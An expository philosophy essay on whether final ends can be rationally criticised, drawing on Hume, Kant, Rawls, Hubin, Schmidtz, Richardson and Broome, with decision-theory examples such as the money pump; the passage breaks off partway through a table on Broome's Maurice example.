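# Can terminal values be irrational? Hypothetical and categorical standards for final ends

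## Terminal values and the two kinds of rational requirement

A terminal value, or final end, is something an agent values for its own sake, while an instrumental value is something the agent values because of what it leads to. Almost everyone accepts that instrumental values can be rationally criticized. For example, evidence can show that a man who takes a useless medicine to get well is making a mistake. Philosophers disagree about whether someone who knows all the facts and makes no error of logic can still be irrational because of her terminal values.

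Two eighteenth-century works still frame the dispute. David Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that reason has no authority over ultimate ends. Immanuel Kant argued in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) that at least one requirement of reason binds every rational being, whatever that being wants.

### Ends and means

The simplest way to find a terminal value is to keep asking why. In *An enquiry concerning the principles of morals* (1751), Hume imagines asking a man why he exercises. The man says he wants to keep his health. Asked why he wants health, he says that sickness is painful. Asked why he hates pain, he has no further answer, since he doesn't avoid pain for the sake of anything else. He might instead say that he wants health so that he can work, work for the money, and money for the pleasure it buys, but that chain also stops. Hume thinks such a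 chain cannot run on forever, so something in it must be "desirable on its own account".

Hume also draws the broader conclusion that reason can never account for ultimate ends, but this needs further argument. Although the man cannot name a further purpose that avoiding pain serves, the way pain feels may itself be a good reason to avoid it, which is roughly Derek Parfit's view.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, in the essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, restates the distinction in the arithmetic of decision theory. A man's sister has pneumonia. With penicillin she has a 0.9 chance of living, and without it a 0.3 chance. He assigns a utility of 1 to her living and 0 to her dying. The expected utility of an action A is the sum, over all the outcomes O, of each outcome's utility times its probability given that action:

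EU(A) = Σ U(O) × P(O | A)

Giving her penicillin scores (1 × 0.9) + (0 × 0.1) = 0.9, and withholding it scores 0.3. The utility function U represents the man's terminal value. Penicillin is not part of U and matters only because it changes the probabilities. If he came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia, he would fight to keep it away from her, but U would stay the same.

A terminal value is something an agent values for its own sake, even if they value other things more. Yudkowsky would let his sister die if saving her meant that a black hole swallowed the Earth, but he would still value her life for its own sake.

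The formula does not test U itself. If the man assigned 1 to his sister's death and 0 to her survival, the same calculation would rank withholding the penicillin first, and the arithmetic would be correct.

### Hume's claim and its two exceptions

In the *Treatise*, Hume argues that reason discovers truth and falsehood, and that only something that represents the world can be true or false. Beliefs represent the world, but passions, his word for desires and emotions, do not. He writes that his anger, like his being thirsty or over five feet tall, refers to nothing beyond itself. He concludes that a passion cannot contradict the truth, so a man who prefers "the destruction of the whole world" to a scratch on his own finger makes no error of reason.

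In two less famous examples, Hume adds that it is not contrary to reason to choose one's own total ruin to spare a stranger the slightest uneasiness, or to prefer what one admits to be one's lesser good. Because his claim covers extreme self-sacrifice and imprudence as well as selfishness, it is not a defence of selfishness.

Hume allows two cases in which a passion counts as unreasonable:

- The passion rests on a false belief, as when someone hopes for or fears a thing that does not exist.
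- The agent, in acting on the passion, chooses means that will not achieve the end, having misjudged causes and effects.

Hume gives the example of wanting a fruit because he thinks it tastes excellent. Once someone convinces him that it tastes bad, he stops wanting it. He adds that even in these two cases, the fault is strictly in the judgment, not the passion.

Hume's exception for false beliefs can apply to a terminal value, but his exception for badly chosen means cannot, because nobody holds a terminal value as a means. Suppose a woman loves a correspondent for his own sake, not knowing that somebody else invented him. Her final end depends on a false belief, and a friend could criticise it by telling her the truth. But this criticism applies only because the belief is false, so if she had all her facts right, Hume would have no grounds to criticise whatever she loved.

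This argument depends on the premise that passions represent nothing. Anyone who thinks valuing something involves taking it to be good will reject that premise, because a person can be wrong about what is good.

Hume's modern followers mostly defend neo-Humean instrumentalism, the view that all reasons for action rest on what the agent in fact desires or values, and pass from ends to means. On this view, a person who ignores the obvious means to her own end goes against her reasons. Hume himself probably did not think so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) illustrates the difference with a case of John Broome's. A man knows that his hotel is on fire and that the window is the only way out. He intends to live, yet he sits on the windowsill singing happily until the flames reach him. He is plainly irrational, but he believes nothing false, so neither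 of Hume's exceptions applies. Conversely, a driver who stays on the 95 North because he wrongly thinks it will take him to Memphis has made a mistake about roads, but his plans are consistent with each other.

Because Hume finds fault only with beliefs, many philosophers now read him as a sceptic about all practical reason, including means-end reasoning, though others dispute this reading. Christine Korsgaard has asked whether an instrumentalist can keep the means-end requirement without relying on a non-instrumental one.

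### Kant's two imperatives

Kant calls the formula of a command of reason an imperative, and he distinguishes two kinds. A hypothetical imperative presents an action as necessary for attaining something else that a person wills, or might will. A categorical imperative presents an action as necessary in itself, "without any reference to another end".

In Kant's geometry example, anyone who wants to divide a line into two equal parts by a reliable method must draw two arcs from its endpoints. This imperative is hypothetical, because somebody with no interest in dividing lines can ignore it. "You ought not to make a deceiving promise" is meant to be categorical, but Kant notices that the same words could express mere advice. If the point is that liars lose people's trust when the truth comes out, the rule holds only for people who want to be trusted. It is categorical only if a lying promise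 is evil in itself. We can test whether an imperative is categorical by asking whether it would still apply if the person gave up the relevant aim.

The contrast extends to requirements in general. A hypothetical requirement binds an agent only if the agent has a certain end, while a categorical requirement binds an agent whatever their ends.

A requirement can apply to everyone without being categorical. Kant believes that every human being wants happiness by a necessity of nature, but he still classes advice about how to become happy as hypothetical. So a proof that everybody shares some end would establish only a hypothetical requirement that applies to everyone.

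Philippa Foot used etiquette to identify another source of confusion, in an argument that Worsnip examines closely in *Immorality and Irrationality*. The rule that one answers a third-person invitation in the third person applies even to people who care nothing for etiquette, but it may give them no reason to comply. The same is true of club rules. A categorical requirement of the sort that matters for terminal values must apply to everyone regardless of their desires and also give them a reason to comply that does not depend on those desires.

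Hypothetical requirements give little basis for criticizing a final end. Kant remarks that the instructions a physician needs to cure his patient and those a poisoner needs to kill him are of equal worth as instructions, since each set achieves its purpose perfectly. One of a person's ends can still count against another. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason*, a person may have to subordinate leisure to professional success because success matters more to her. But this criticism is possible only because she has a second end.

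### The grass-counter

Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, imagined a man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass in park squares, well-trimmed lawns and other geometrically shaped areas. The man is otherwise intelligent and supports himself by solving difficult mathematical problems for a fee. Rawls defined a person's good by the plan of life the person would choose after careful thought and with full awareness of the relevant facts. He accepted that, by this definition, counting grass is good for the man if his nature is to enjoy that and nothing else, and nobody can feasibly change his nature.

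A slightly stricter version of Rawls's example better tests whether terminal values can be irrational. Rawls's man enjoys counting blades of grass, so someone could reply that his real end is pleasure, which is an ordinary thing to want. Suppose instead that counting them is his only final end, and that he would continue even if he stopped enjoying it. He is clear-headed, knows every relevant fact and harms nobody. He eats, sleeps and does the mathematics so that he can count. Philosophers call an imagined agent like this, with bizarre values, full information and no inconsistency, an ideally coherent eccentric.

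The details of the case rule out the easy criticisms. The grass-counter has no false belief of the kind covered by Hume's first exception, and he chooses his means well. He has no other final end that the counting could frustrate. Some theorists discount any desire that would not survive calm and well-informed reflection, but his would survive it. If he is still irrational, it must be because he fails to meet a standard that does not depend on his ends.

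### Incoherent, unreasonable or immoral

People who call a value irrational may mean that it clashes with the agent's other attitudes, that there is no good reason for it, or only that it is wicked.

The complaint about clashing attitudes concerns coherence, which is how well an agent's attitudes fit together, whether or not there is good reason for any of them. The complaint about reasons concerns normative reasons, the facts that count in favour of an action or attitude. Many philosophers now call coherence "structural" rationality and responding to reasons "substantive" rationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) illustrates the difference with a shopper and a gambler. The shopper intends to buy groceries today and believes that she must get on her bike now to do it, but does not intend to get on her bike. We can tell that something has gone wrong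 without knowing whether the trip is worth making. The gambler stakes his life savings on a horse race. His attitudes may fit together perfectly, but he has strong reasons not to make the bet.

A person's attitudes can be incoherent even when each is acceptable on its own. The shopper's reasons may permit her either to go or to stay at home, her belief about the bike may be true, and no moral question arises. Only the combination of her attitudes is faulty. Values can be incoherent in the same way. Someone might rank music above painting, painting above gardening, and gardening above music, though each ranking would be sensible alone.

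The grass-counter's value is coherent and harmless, but on some views he has no good reason to hold it. On a desire-based theory, an agent's ultimate reasons come from the agent's desires, so he has excellent reason to count. On a value-based theory, they come from what is worth wanting, whatever the agent desires, and it is hard to see what is worth wanting in a tally of grass. The desire-based theory seems generous to the grass-counter, but it has alarming implications in other cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on instrumental rationality describes a madman whose strongest desire is to start a nuclear war, and who knows that pressing a certain button will do it. A desire-based theory implies that he ought to press it.

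A person can be wicked without being incoherent. In Foot's words, the man who rejects morality can be "convicted of villainy but not of inconsistency". Worsnip gives the example of the fictional assassin Villanelle, who intends to kill a woman in the most violent way possible and believes that this means using a cleaver. If she then intends to use the cleaver, her attitudes are perfectly coherent.

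It is harder to say whether a value can be immoral without going against the agent's reasons. Foot thought that it could, since a person who does not care about morality may have no reason to obey it. Worsnip thinks that gross immorality always involves a failure to respond to reasons, except in cases of blameless ignorance. Even that exception shows that a value can be immoral without such a failure. Suppose that hunting for sport is wrong, and that a woman who prizes it has strong but misleading evidence that animal suffering does not matter morally. Her value is immoral, yet she is coherent and responds sensibly to the reasons available to her.

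Worsnip also argues that Foot's own case against categorical moral requirements relies on the ambiguity of "irrational". She reasons that if moral requirements were categorical in the strong sense, breaking them would be irrational, and that since the villain is not irrational, moral requirements are not categorical in that sense. The first premise is plausible only if "irrational" means failing to respond to reasons, while the claim that the villain is not irrational is obvious only if the word means incoherent. This diagnosis seems right, though it leaves open what reasons the villain has. The grass-counter's perfect coherence is likewise compatible with his having no good reason to count.

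Some philosophers, such as Broome, use "rational" to mean only coherent. For them the grass-counter is rational by definition, and the open question is whether he has any reason to value what he values. Others deny that coherence is a separate standard and try to explain it as a by-product of responding correctly to reasons.

### Content and origin

Rawls expected readers to resist the example and look for another explanation for the man's behavior. Perhaps, he suggested, the man is "peculiarly neurotic", acquired an aversion to human fellowship early in life, and counts grass to avoid dealing with people.

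This changes the case in two ways. If the man counts in order to avoid people, counting is a means, and we can ask whether it is a good one. The story also gives his way of life a suspicious history, which could remain even if counting became an end in itself. Suppose he started counting out of fear, but the fear faded years ago and he now values counting for its own sake. He would then want exactly what the original grass-counter wants, and only his past would be different.

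Criticism of a value's content is about what the agent values. If counting grass is not worth a life's devotion, that is true whether the man who counts it had an untroubled childhood or a fearful one. Criticism of a value's origin is about how the agent came to have it, and it can also apply to values whose content nobody would question. For example, music is a perfectly good thing to love, but a woman who loves it only because a hypnotist made her love it acquired that love in a strange way.

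Hume's exception for passions founded on false beliefs is hard to place under either kind of requirement, because "founded" can describe what sustains a passion now or what started it. His fruit example fits the first reading, since the longing ends when the mistake does. But a value can outlast the mistake that produced it, as when a man takes up a cause because of a lie, learns the truth, and remains devoted to the cause. He no longer believes the lie, so if his devotion is irrational, Hume's exception on that reading does not explain why.

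## What reasoning about means can say about final ends

Holding a terminal value changes how a person spends her time and what she will give up, which can help or hurt the other things she cares about. So even someone who believes only in means-end reasoning can evaluate having a final end by these effects, although Hume's complaint about badly chosen means cannot apply to the value itself.

*Instrumentalism* (Fehige 2001) defines the doctrine as the view that means can be more or less rational but ends cannot, and that reason never requires a person to have one end rather than another, "except where the extent to which we attain our ends is at stake". This exception allows reasoning about means to support having one end rather than another.

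### The two claims of neo-Humean instrumentalism

Hubin (2001), in *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality*, splits neo-Humean instrumentalism into two claims:

- Reasons pass from ends to means. If a woman has a reason to be in Boston by noon, she has a reason to catch the train that will get her there.
- An agent's reasons rest, in the end, on the agent's own motivational states. Hubin thinks the relevant states are intrinsic valuings, meaning what the agent values for its own sake. Other neo-Humeans prefer desires or preferences.

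Hubin calls the first claim pure instrumentalism. It applies to the parts of an end as well as to its causes, so a reason to play a sonata is also a reason to play its first movement.

A person can accept the first claim and reject the second. Two foresters may agree that a reason to preserve a wood is also a reason to put out a fire in it. One thinks the reason exists because people care about the wood, while the other thinks it exists because the wood is worth preserving whether or not anyone cares. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the claim that reasons pass from ends to means is compatible with both desire-based and value-based theories.

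Almost everyone accepts some version of the first claim, but it is hard to state exactly. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a man has a reason to improve his college's policies, but the rules require unanimity and the only way to get it is to kill an old don who resists every change. Some philosophers deny that he has any reason to kill the don. Others think he has one, and that saying so sounds odd only because the reasons against murder are much stronger.

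The second claim is the one that protects final ends from criticism. A common objection is that it lets people create reasons out of nothing. If merely having an end gives someone a reason to pursue it, a man who takes up grass-counting for no reason gets a reason to buy a clicker and a ball of string. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that many philosophers find this "bootstrapping" implausible. Hubin accepts that final ends have no reasons behind them. He treats them as brute facts about a person's psychology, and a reason, in the relevant sense, as only a relation between an action and those facts.

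If both claims are true, a critic of someone's final end has only that person's ends to work with.

### Amelia and the cost of having an end

Hubin's main example is Amelia, who has an overbearing mother. In the first version of the story, Amelia keeps saying things that start quarrels, although she doesn't want to quarrel, so her conduct works against her ends. In the second version, she wants a healthy relationship with her mother more than anything, and she pursues harmony because she mistakenly thinks peace will eventually make her mother less overbearing. Her mother will change only if Amelia stands up to her. Hubin adds that if Amelia has no evidence of this, her mistake does not count against her rationality, but telling her to stop keeping the peace would still be good advice.

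In both versions, Amelia's actions are open to criticism but her final end is not. In the third version, the end itself causes the trouble. A healthy relationship would now take so much of her effort that she could achieve nothing else she cares about. That alone is no reason to stop valuing it, since many people value a house by the sea that they will never be able to afford. But as long as Amelia values the relationship for its own sake, she keeps spending time on it, even though she knows the effort is hopeless. She would achieve more of her other ends if she stopped caring about it. By means-end reasoning, then, she should get rid of the desire, provided that doing so wouldn't set back her other ends too much.

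Some invented figures help to show how this works. Suppose that, by Amelia's present values, a healthy relationship is worth 50. Her other projects will come to 30 if she keeps trying to fix things with her mother and to 60 if she doesn't. Let p be the chance that trying succeeds, and c the cost of making herself stop caring. Assume also that the relationship has no chance unless she tries. Then:

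Keeping the end = 50p + 30

Losing the end = 60 − c

In Hubin's story p is 0, so Amelia should try to lose the end as long as c is less than 30. If p were 0.8, keeping the end would score 70, and she should keep it no matter how easily she could lose it.

This calculation counts the healthy relationship at its full 50. Amelia concludes that she can't get it and that wanting it has serious drawbacks, not that it is worth less than she thought. Hubin says explicitly that a neo-Humean can find that a person has reason to extinguish a final end, but cannot find the end "intrinsically rational or irrational".

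The same reasoning can count against any end, given unlucky enough circumstances. Imagine a regime whose police torment the families of people who love music. A man living there has a very strong reason to stop loving music if he can, but nobody would infer that music isn't worth loving. The criticism would also disappear if the regime fell, even if his love of music stayed the same.

Some philosophers think a theory of practical rationality should also allow us to criticize final ends for what they are. Hubin replies that this demand begs the question, since a central part of the neo-Humean view is that we can't. His reply seems fair, because the demand can't serve as a neutral test, but it doesn't independently support the neo-Humean view either. If there are good reasons for or against ends that don't depend on what the agent values, a theory with only Hubin's two claims will leave them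 out.

The grass-counter mostly avoids Amelia's problem because he has no other final end for the counting to crowd out. If he also loved a sister and neglected her to count grass, he might have reason to care less about counting.

Even he could have an instrumental reason to change. Suppose he cares so much about getting the number right that he becomes anxious and loses his place. If he came to value quiet walks instead, and counted only out of habit, he would count more blades over his lifetime. His only final end would then give him a reason to stop having it. This is strange, but it follows from the same kind of calculation as Amelia's. A grass-counter with steadier nerves would not have this reason to change.

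Another possible criticism is that the grass-counter does not have the end at all. Fehige points out that it matters how much we build into the notion of an end before we declare ends immune from criticism. On Fehige's account, something is dear to a person if, when sober, awake and undistracted, she would be pleased to picture it fully and vividly, or at least happier than she would be picturing its opposite. A man who felt nothing at the thought of either a fully counted lawn or an uncounted one would have a compulsion rather than an end. But someone can dislike doing a thing and still be glad that she does it, as a daughter may dread sitting with her dying father yet be glad to think of herself there. So the grass-counter could stop enjoying the counting and still pass Fehige's test.

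### Choosing a final end for a reason

Amelia has a means-end reason to lose a final end. Schmidtz argues in *Choosing Ends* that people can also have means-end reasons to acquire one.

Schmidtz gives the example of Kate, a teenager who has no idea what to do with her life but wants a career and the goals that come with it. She decides on surgery, goes to medical school, and comes to pursue surgery for its own sake. Schmidtz calls her teenage end of settling on a career a maieutic end, after the Greek word for midwifery. A maieutic end is one that a person achieves by coming to have other ends.

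This can look like a contradiction, because if Kate took up surgery in order to have a career, surgery seems to be a means. Schmidtz answers that the reasons for choosing an end can differ from the reasons for pursuing it. A young academic might cultivate a love of writing because people who love writing tend to get good jobs. If the plan works, she will love writing, and it would be odd to expect her to lose interest when she retires.

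A means also stops being worth pursuing once the further end it serves is gone. If Kate operated only for prestige and stopped caring about prestige, she would have no reason left to operate. But when she settles on surgery, she achieves the end of settling on a career. That end is then gone, yet she has as much reason to operate as ever.

One might still object that choosing something as a final end means taking it to be good in itself, so the grounds for choosing it and for pursuing it must be the same. Schmidtz replies that people often choose an end before they have the attitude that goes with it, hoping to grow into that attitude. Whether they succeed is an empirical question. Schmidtz also imagines Kate, who wants someone to devote herself to, marries, and then loses her husband in a car accident. Her devotion to him no longer gives her someone to live for. If it were only a means to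 that, she ought to drop it and look for a replacement, but she can't. This is convincing as psychology, and it is enough to show that a person can acquire a real final end for the sake of something else.

Schmidtz then tries to show that no end in the whole structure needs to go without a justification. In Kate's case the argument runs as follows:

1. Kate studies anatomy as a means to being a surgeon.
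2. She chose surgery because choosing it gave her a career.
3. She wanted a career because a career is one way of having something to live for.
4. Having something to live for strengthens her will to survive, and so helps her to survive.
5. Surviving allows her to go on being a surgeon.

The wish to survive begins as a biological fact about Kate, with no reason behind it. But the strength of a person's will to live varies, and Schmidtz thinks it decays in people who find nothing to live for. Once Kate has a career in surgery to live for, she has a reason to survive that she didn't have before. Her chain of reasons is now circular, but Schmidtz denies that the circle is vicious, because each link is a factual claim that could have turned out false. The original instinct only starts the process, like a launching pad that is left behind. For people who have no wish to live, another desire might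 start it, such as a desire for happiness or an aversion to boredom, but the argument needs some such desire to begin.

It is less clear that the circle justifies anything. The factual links establish that Kate's ends help one another. Whether she had a reason for her first step depends on Hubin's second claim. If a bare wish to survive gives her a reason to do what helps her survive, then she had a reason to choose surgery from the beginning and didn't need to close the circle. If a bare wish gives her no reason, then she had no reason to pass from one end to the next. Her situation is then like that of five people in a ring who have each promised to pay the next person once they are paid themselves. Even if they are all sincere, nobody gets paid.

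Schmidtz could answer that mutual support itself provides justification. Rawls held a similar view about moral beliefs, which he thought we justify by "everything fitting together into one coherent view" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning*). Ends may work the same way. But this answer relies on a standard of coherence as well as on means and ends, and Schmidtz's stated aim is to use only the ordinary means-end conception.

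The end of settling on a career gives Kate no reason to choose one final end over another, because she could satisfy it by becoming a surgeon, an astronaut or a jazz guitarist. But having something to live for comes in degrees, and Schmidtz uses this to compare ends. Kate's friends find her guitar playing intolerable, so music would never give her the sense of competence that surgery does. People who build model ships want the work to be intricate, and would lose interest if a ship took only a moment to assemble. Bob, who wants to be high on drugs for its own sake, would become less able to pursue anything, less inclined to care about anything, and useless to the people who might have depended on him.

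So means-end reasoning can rank final ends, at least for a person who wants something to live for. Bob has a good reason to reject a life of intoxication even if he thinks being high is good in itself. When Kate can't rank careers this way, Schmidtz thinks it can be rational for her simply to pick one and pursue it.

The ranking, however, measures the effect that each end would have on the person who adopted it. For Schmidtz, how much an end gives a person to live for depends on whether she feels, while pursuing it, that her work matters. A man might believe that ending world hunger matters more than coaching children's football, yet find that coaching gives him more to live for because the larger task leaves him overwhelmed and frustrated. Schmidtz's test can therefore favour coaching even though the man himself considers it less important, so it can hardly be a test of how important the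 ends are.

Schmidtz's example of a chess grandmaster comes closest to supporting a criticism of a contented eccentric. The grandmaster is perfectly satisfied with chess, but partly because his devotion to it has withered his capacity to find anything else important. He might have had more to live for if he had chosen differently, and if he ever tires of chess he will have nothing. Schmidtz does not press this too far, and mentions the mathematician Paul Erdős, who had no home, job or family, but lived to eighty-three and published around fifteen hundred papers. The criticism depends on what else the grandmaster could have become. It fails if no other life would have gripped him as much, and it would fail equally for a man in the same position who had devoted himself to something much sillier than chess.

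The grass-counter does well by these standards. He finds counting supremely important and he is good at it. The work is painstaking, and he won't run out of it because the grass keeps growing back. His reasons also form a circle, as Kate's do, since counting gives him something to live for, which helps keep him alive, and staying alive lets him count. Nobody depends on his totals, and he would have nothing left if he grew tired of them. But Rawls's original man cannot enjoy anything else, so no richer life is open to him. The stricter version, whose only final end is counting, would want a richer life only if it helped him count. For him, Schmidtz's advice about how to find more to live for is a hypothetical requirement that depends on an end he doesn't have.

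### Making a vague end more definite

Aristotle wrote that we deliberate about means, not ends. Kolnai (1962) disagrees in *Deliberation is of Ends*. According to *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, Kolnai held that all genuinely practical reasoning is about ends, and that reasoning about means is really theoretical. This is more plausible than it sounds, because a traveller who works out which train will reach Boston by noon is learning a fact about trains, which somebody with no wish to go there could work out just as well.

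Wiggins (1980), in *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, argues that Aristotle's own remark allows for deliberation about ends. Aristotle's phrase for what we deliberate about, "toward the end", can cover both means to an end and constituents of it. A cloak is a means to keeping warm because it causes warmth. A constituent is something that, once we have it, already counts as achieving the end in whole or in part. A man who asks whether friendship belongs to a good life is trying to decide what a good life is, not what friendship causes. Wiggins reads Aristotle as treating this as an intellectual problem, which people can solve well or badly.

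Many ends are too vague to act on until someone has done this work. Millgram (2008), in *Specificationism*, gives the example of Aramis, a transport system on which French government bodies and the contractor Matra spent about half a billion francs in the 1970s and 1980s. Passengers would enter a destination and ride there without stops or changes. A commuter might well want such a system built, but the planners had to finish deciding what they wanted before anyone could order a single part.

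Richardson (1994), in *Specifying ends*, calls this kind of thinking specification, and distinguishes it from deducing a conclusion from a rule and from finding a means. Suppose Ruth values being a good friend for its own sake. Her friend Daniel has written a novel and is about to quit his job to write another. He asks for her opinion of the novel, which she thinks is bad.

Ruth needs to decide what being a good friend to Daniel amounts to here. She might take it to mean sparing him pain, or helping him to see his situation accurately. She can't deduce what to do from her end, because "be a good friend" doesn't settle every case in advance. She doesn't lack a means either, since she knows how to praise the book and how to criticize it.

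She could just pick one, but her decision would be arbitrary. Richardson's dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, addresses this problem by looking to the person's other ends. Ruth also values honesty, and she cares about Daniel's young daughter, who depends on his salary. Those ends favour the second reading, so she decides that a good friend tells hard truths, gently, when a lot depends on them. She may adjust her other ends too. Perhaps she used to think that honesty required her to volunteer her opinion of everything, and now thinks she can keep quiet about Daniel's haircut. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this method as one in which we "prune and adjust" the things we care about so that they support each other better, and none of them has to be a fixed standard for the rest.

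Schmidtz doubts that working out the constituents of an end amounts to assessing the end. A man who has decided to wear a suit can wonder whether to put on the maroon tie without questioning the suit. Richardson anticipates a related worry, that "deliberation is of ends" may be a purely verbal victory. Even if we can deliberate about our ends, it doesn't follow that we can change them rationally.

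Whether Ruth has revised her end or only interpreted it depends on what she valued before. We can think of an end as dividing possible outcomes into those that satisfy it, those that fail it, and those it leaves undecided. If Ruth had never had a view about comforting lies, her decision settles an undecided case without contradicting anything she valued earlier, so she has only interpreted her end. But if she used to value a comforting lie as friendship at its best and now regards the same lie as a failure of friendship, she has revised her end, because an outcome that used to satisfy it no longer does.

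Specification can therefore change a final end, and Schmidtz's example of the tie is too minor to rule this out. Small revisions over many years can even add up to a large change. But Ruth changed her end because the new version fitted better with her honesty and her concern for a child. She never asked whether friendship was worth valuing, and with this method she could find out only by seeing how well friendship fitted with everything else she cared about.

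The encyclopedia describes two more ambitious versions of the idea. In John Stuart Mill's "experiments in living", people find out what the parts of happiness are by trying different ways of life. John Dewey thought we should stay open to rethinking even our ultimate aims in light of what works. A man who has always valued company might spend a year alone and discover that solitude suits him better. He still needs some way to judge that the year went well. A neo-Humean would have no objection if he judges by what he already wanted or by how satisfied he feels. But judging that solitude is worth more than company, regardless of what he wants, goes beyond means-end reasoning.

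Aristotle, as Wiggins reads him, openly takes that further step. He holds that we wish for something because we think it good, not the other way around. A self-indulgent man can then be wrong about the end itself, and his choices reveal his misconception. This would make specification a much more powerful form of criticism, but only by assuming that there is something for the self-indulgent man to be wrong about, which a neo-Humean denies.

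The grass-counter must also specify his end. He must decide whether a torn blade counts, whether clover counts, and what to do if someone mows the lawn before he finishes. He might discover that he really values knowing exactly how many things a regular shape contains. Paving stones would then do as well as grass, and his end would begin to resemble an interest in mathematics, which most people would find easier to understand. But nothing obliges him to interpret his end that way. Ruth had her honesty and Daniel's daughter to help her choose between two readings of friendship, whereas the grass-counter has no other final end. If he decides that clover counts, nothing else he cares about could make that decision wrong.

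## Whether consistency requirements limit what an agent may value

A person with several final ends usually can't achieve them all, so she has to rank them. According to Morris and Ripstein in *Practical Reason and Preference*, the traditional theory of rational choice requires her ranking to be complete, so that she can compare any two alternatives. It must also be transitive, which means that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C.

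These are requirements of coherence, so a neo-Humean can accept them without judging any end on its own. Kim, in *The Locality and Globality of Instrumental Rationality*, quotes the economist Allais, who held that ends must be consistent but are otherwise "completely arbitrary".

A woman who ranks music above painting, painting above gardening, and gardening above music violates transitivity, so she has to change something. She could make her ranking transitive by reversing any one of the three preferences, and the transitivity requirement doesn't determine which one.

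### Turning preferences into numbers

Decision theory also requires preferences between gambles to be consistent. Under one standard axiom, independence, anyone who prefers A to B must also prefer a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C. If an agent's preferences satisfy all the axioms, we can assign a utility to each outcome so that she always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. These utilities only record preferences she already has, whereas in Yudkowsky's penicillin example the utilities came first and the ranking of actions followed from them.

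Bizarre preferences can pass this test as easily as ordinary ones. Suppose that Hume's man, who prefers the destruction of the world to a scratch on his finger, gives a utility of 1 to an ordinary day, 0.9 to the end of the world and 0 to a scratch. If an option carries a probability s of a scratch and otherwise leads to an ordinary day, then:

EU = (1 − s) × 1 + s × 0 = 1 − s

He would therefore rather destroy the world than run a risk of more than 10% of getting a scratch. The axioms forbid him to be willing to destroy the world to avoid a 20% risk but not a 30% risk, but they give us no objection to the 0.9.

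Consistency requirements cannot rule out one set of values without also ruling out its exact opposite. Multiplying all of a person's utilities by −1 reverses all her preferences, and the new preferences satisfy the axioms whenever the old ones did. So for every consistent philanthropist, there could be an equally consistent agent who ranks the same outcomes in the opposite order.

### The money pump

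The usual argument for transitivity is that a trader can exploit anyone whose preferences run in a circle. Suppose the woman with the circular ranking owns a spade, and the trader has an easel and a guitar. She wants each swap enough to pay a dollar for it.

1. She pays $1 to exchange the spade for the easel, because she prefers painting to gardening.
2. She pays $1 to exchange the easel for the guitar, because she prefers music to painting.
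3. She pays $1 to exchange the guitar for the spade, because she prefers gardening to music.

She now has the spade she started with and $3 less, and the trader can begin again. Philosophers call such a person a money pump.

The argument assumes that she would rather keep her $3, so the criticism is based on her own preferences. It also assumes that she considers each trade without looking ahead. If she foresaw the third trade, she might refuse the first.

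*Rational choice* develops a more general version of this idea. If a person's choices could lead her through a series of decisions to a certain outcome, they are rational only if she would also have been willing to pick that outcome directly from everything the series could have led to. The woman fails this test because she would never have picked a spade and a $3 loss over simply keeping the spade. But suppose the trades were free, and she would happily take any of the three objects if offered all of them at once. She could then go round the circle as often as she liked and still pass the test, because wherever she stopped, she would have something she was willing to pick directly. *Rational choice* therefore concludes that such reasoning puts some constraints on choices among ends, but only weak ones.

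Some philosophers reject transitivity as a general requirement. Baumann (2022), in *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, argues that it applies only in some cases, because functions that measure differences in utility need not be linear. Warren Quinn's example of the self-torturer (1990) helps explain the appeal of this view, since it involves intransitive preferences that don't look foolish. A man wears a device that causes pain, and he gets money each time he turns it up a notch. He always prefers the higher of two neighbouring settings, since the extra money seems worth the tiny extra pain. Yet he prefers the first setting, with no pain and no money, to the last, where he is rich and in agony.

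Even if transitivity is a requirement, it can be hard to tell when someone has violated it. Hubin imagines a spa with a Jacuzzi, a sauna and a swimming pool, where it costs a dollar to enter any room. Arnold comes in tired from work and pays a dollar to sit in the Jacuzzi for twenty minutes. He then pays another dollar for the sauna, another for a workout in the pool, and another to go back to the Jacuzzi. Since his first soak he has spent $3 to end up where he was, like the woman with the spade, but nobody would call him irrational.

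Hubin concludes that behaviour alone cannot show that anyone's preferences are inconsistent, because we also need to know what they care about. We find fault with the woman in the money pump because we refuse to believe that any sensible preferences lie behind her trades. But perhaps she wants to own each object for a short time, in which case $3 may be a fair price. Hubin also rejects revealed preference, the doctrine held by some economists that a preference is nothing more than a disposition to choose. He argues that if it were true, nobody could ever fail to maximise their own utility, because we could always find preferences that fit what they did.

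### Maurice's three choices

Arnold's defence depends on describing his options more finely, so that a Jacuzzi after a workout is a different option from a Jacuzzi after a day at the office. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, uses a similar example from the economist Amartya Sen. A friend offers you two desserts and will eat whichever one you leave. You choose a big apple over an orange, and an orange over a small apple. But when the choice is between a big apple and a small one, you politely take the small one. Your choices form a cycle only if we ignore your manners. Taking the big apple and leaving your friend the small one is a different outcome from taking it and leaving her an orange.

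In *Can a Humean be moderate?*, Broome (1993) distinguishes two kinds of Humean. An extreme Humean thinks that no preference can be irrational and places no requirements on combinations of preferences. A moderate Humean agrees about individual preferences but thinks that some combinations are irrational, including those that violate transitivity. Broome argues that redescription makes the moderate position unsustainable.

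His example is Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. This looks like a circle. But Maurice explains that he doesn't want to look like a coward, as he would if he turned down a mountain to stay at home. Nobody will think him a coward for turning down Rome. He therefore counts two outcomes where we counted one: staying at home when the alternative was Rome (Hr), and staying at home when the alternative was mountaineering (Hm). If R is Rome and M is mountaineering, his ranking is:

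Hr > R > M > Hm

This ranking is transitive and yields all three of his choices.

Maurice's explanation is believable, but the method doesn't depend on having a good explanation. Suppose we describe every option by what the person turned down to get it. Three options then become six refined outcomes, because each can come from either of two choices:

| Offer | What Maurice picks | What he turns down |
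|---|---|---|
| Home or Rome | Home instead of Rome | Rome instead of home |
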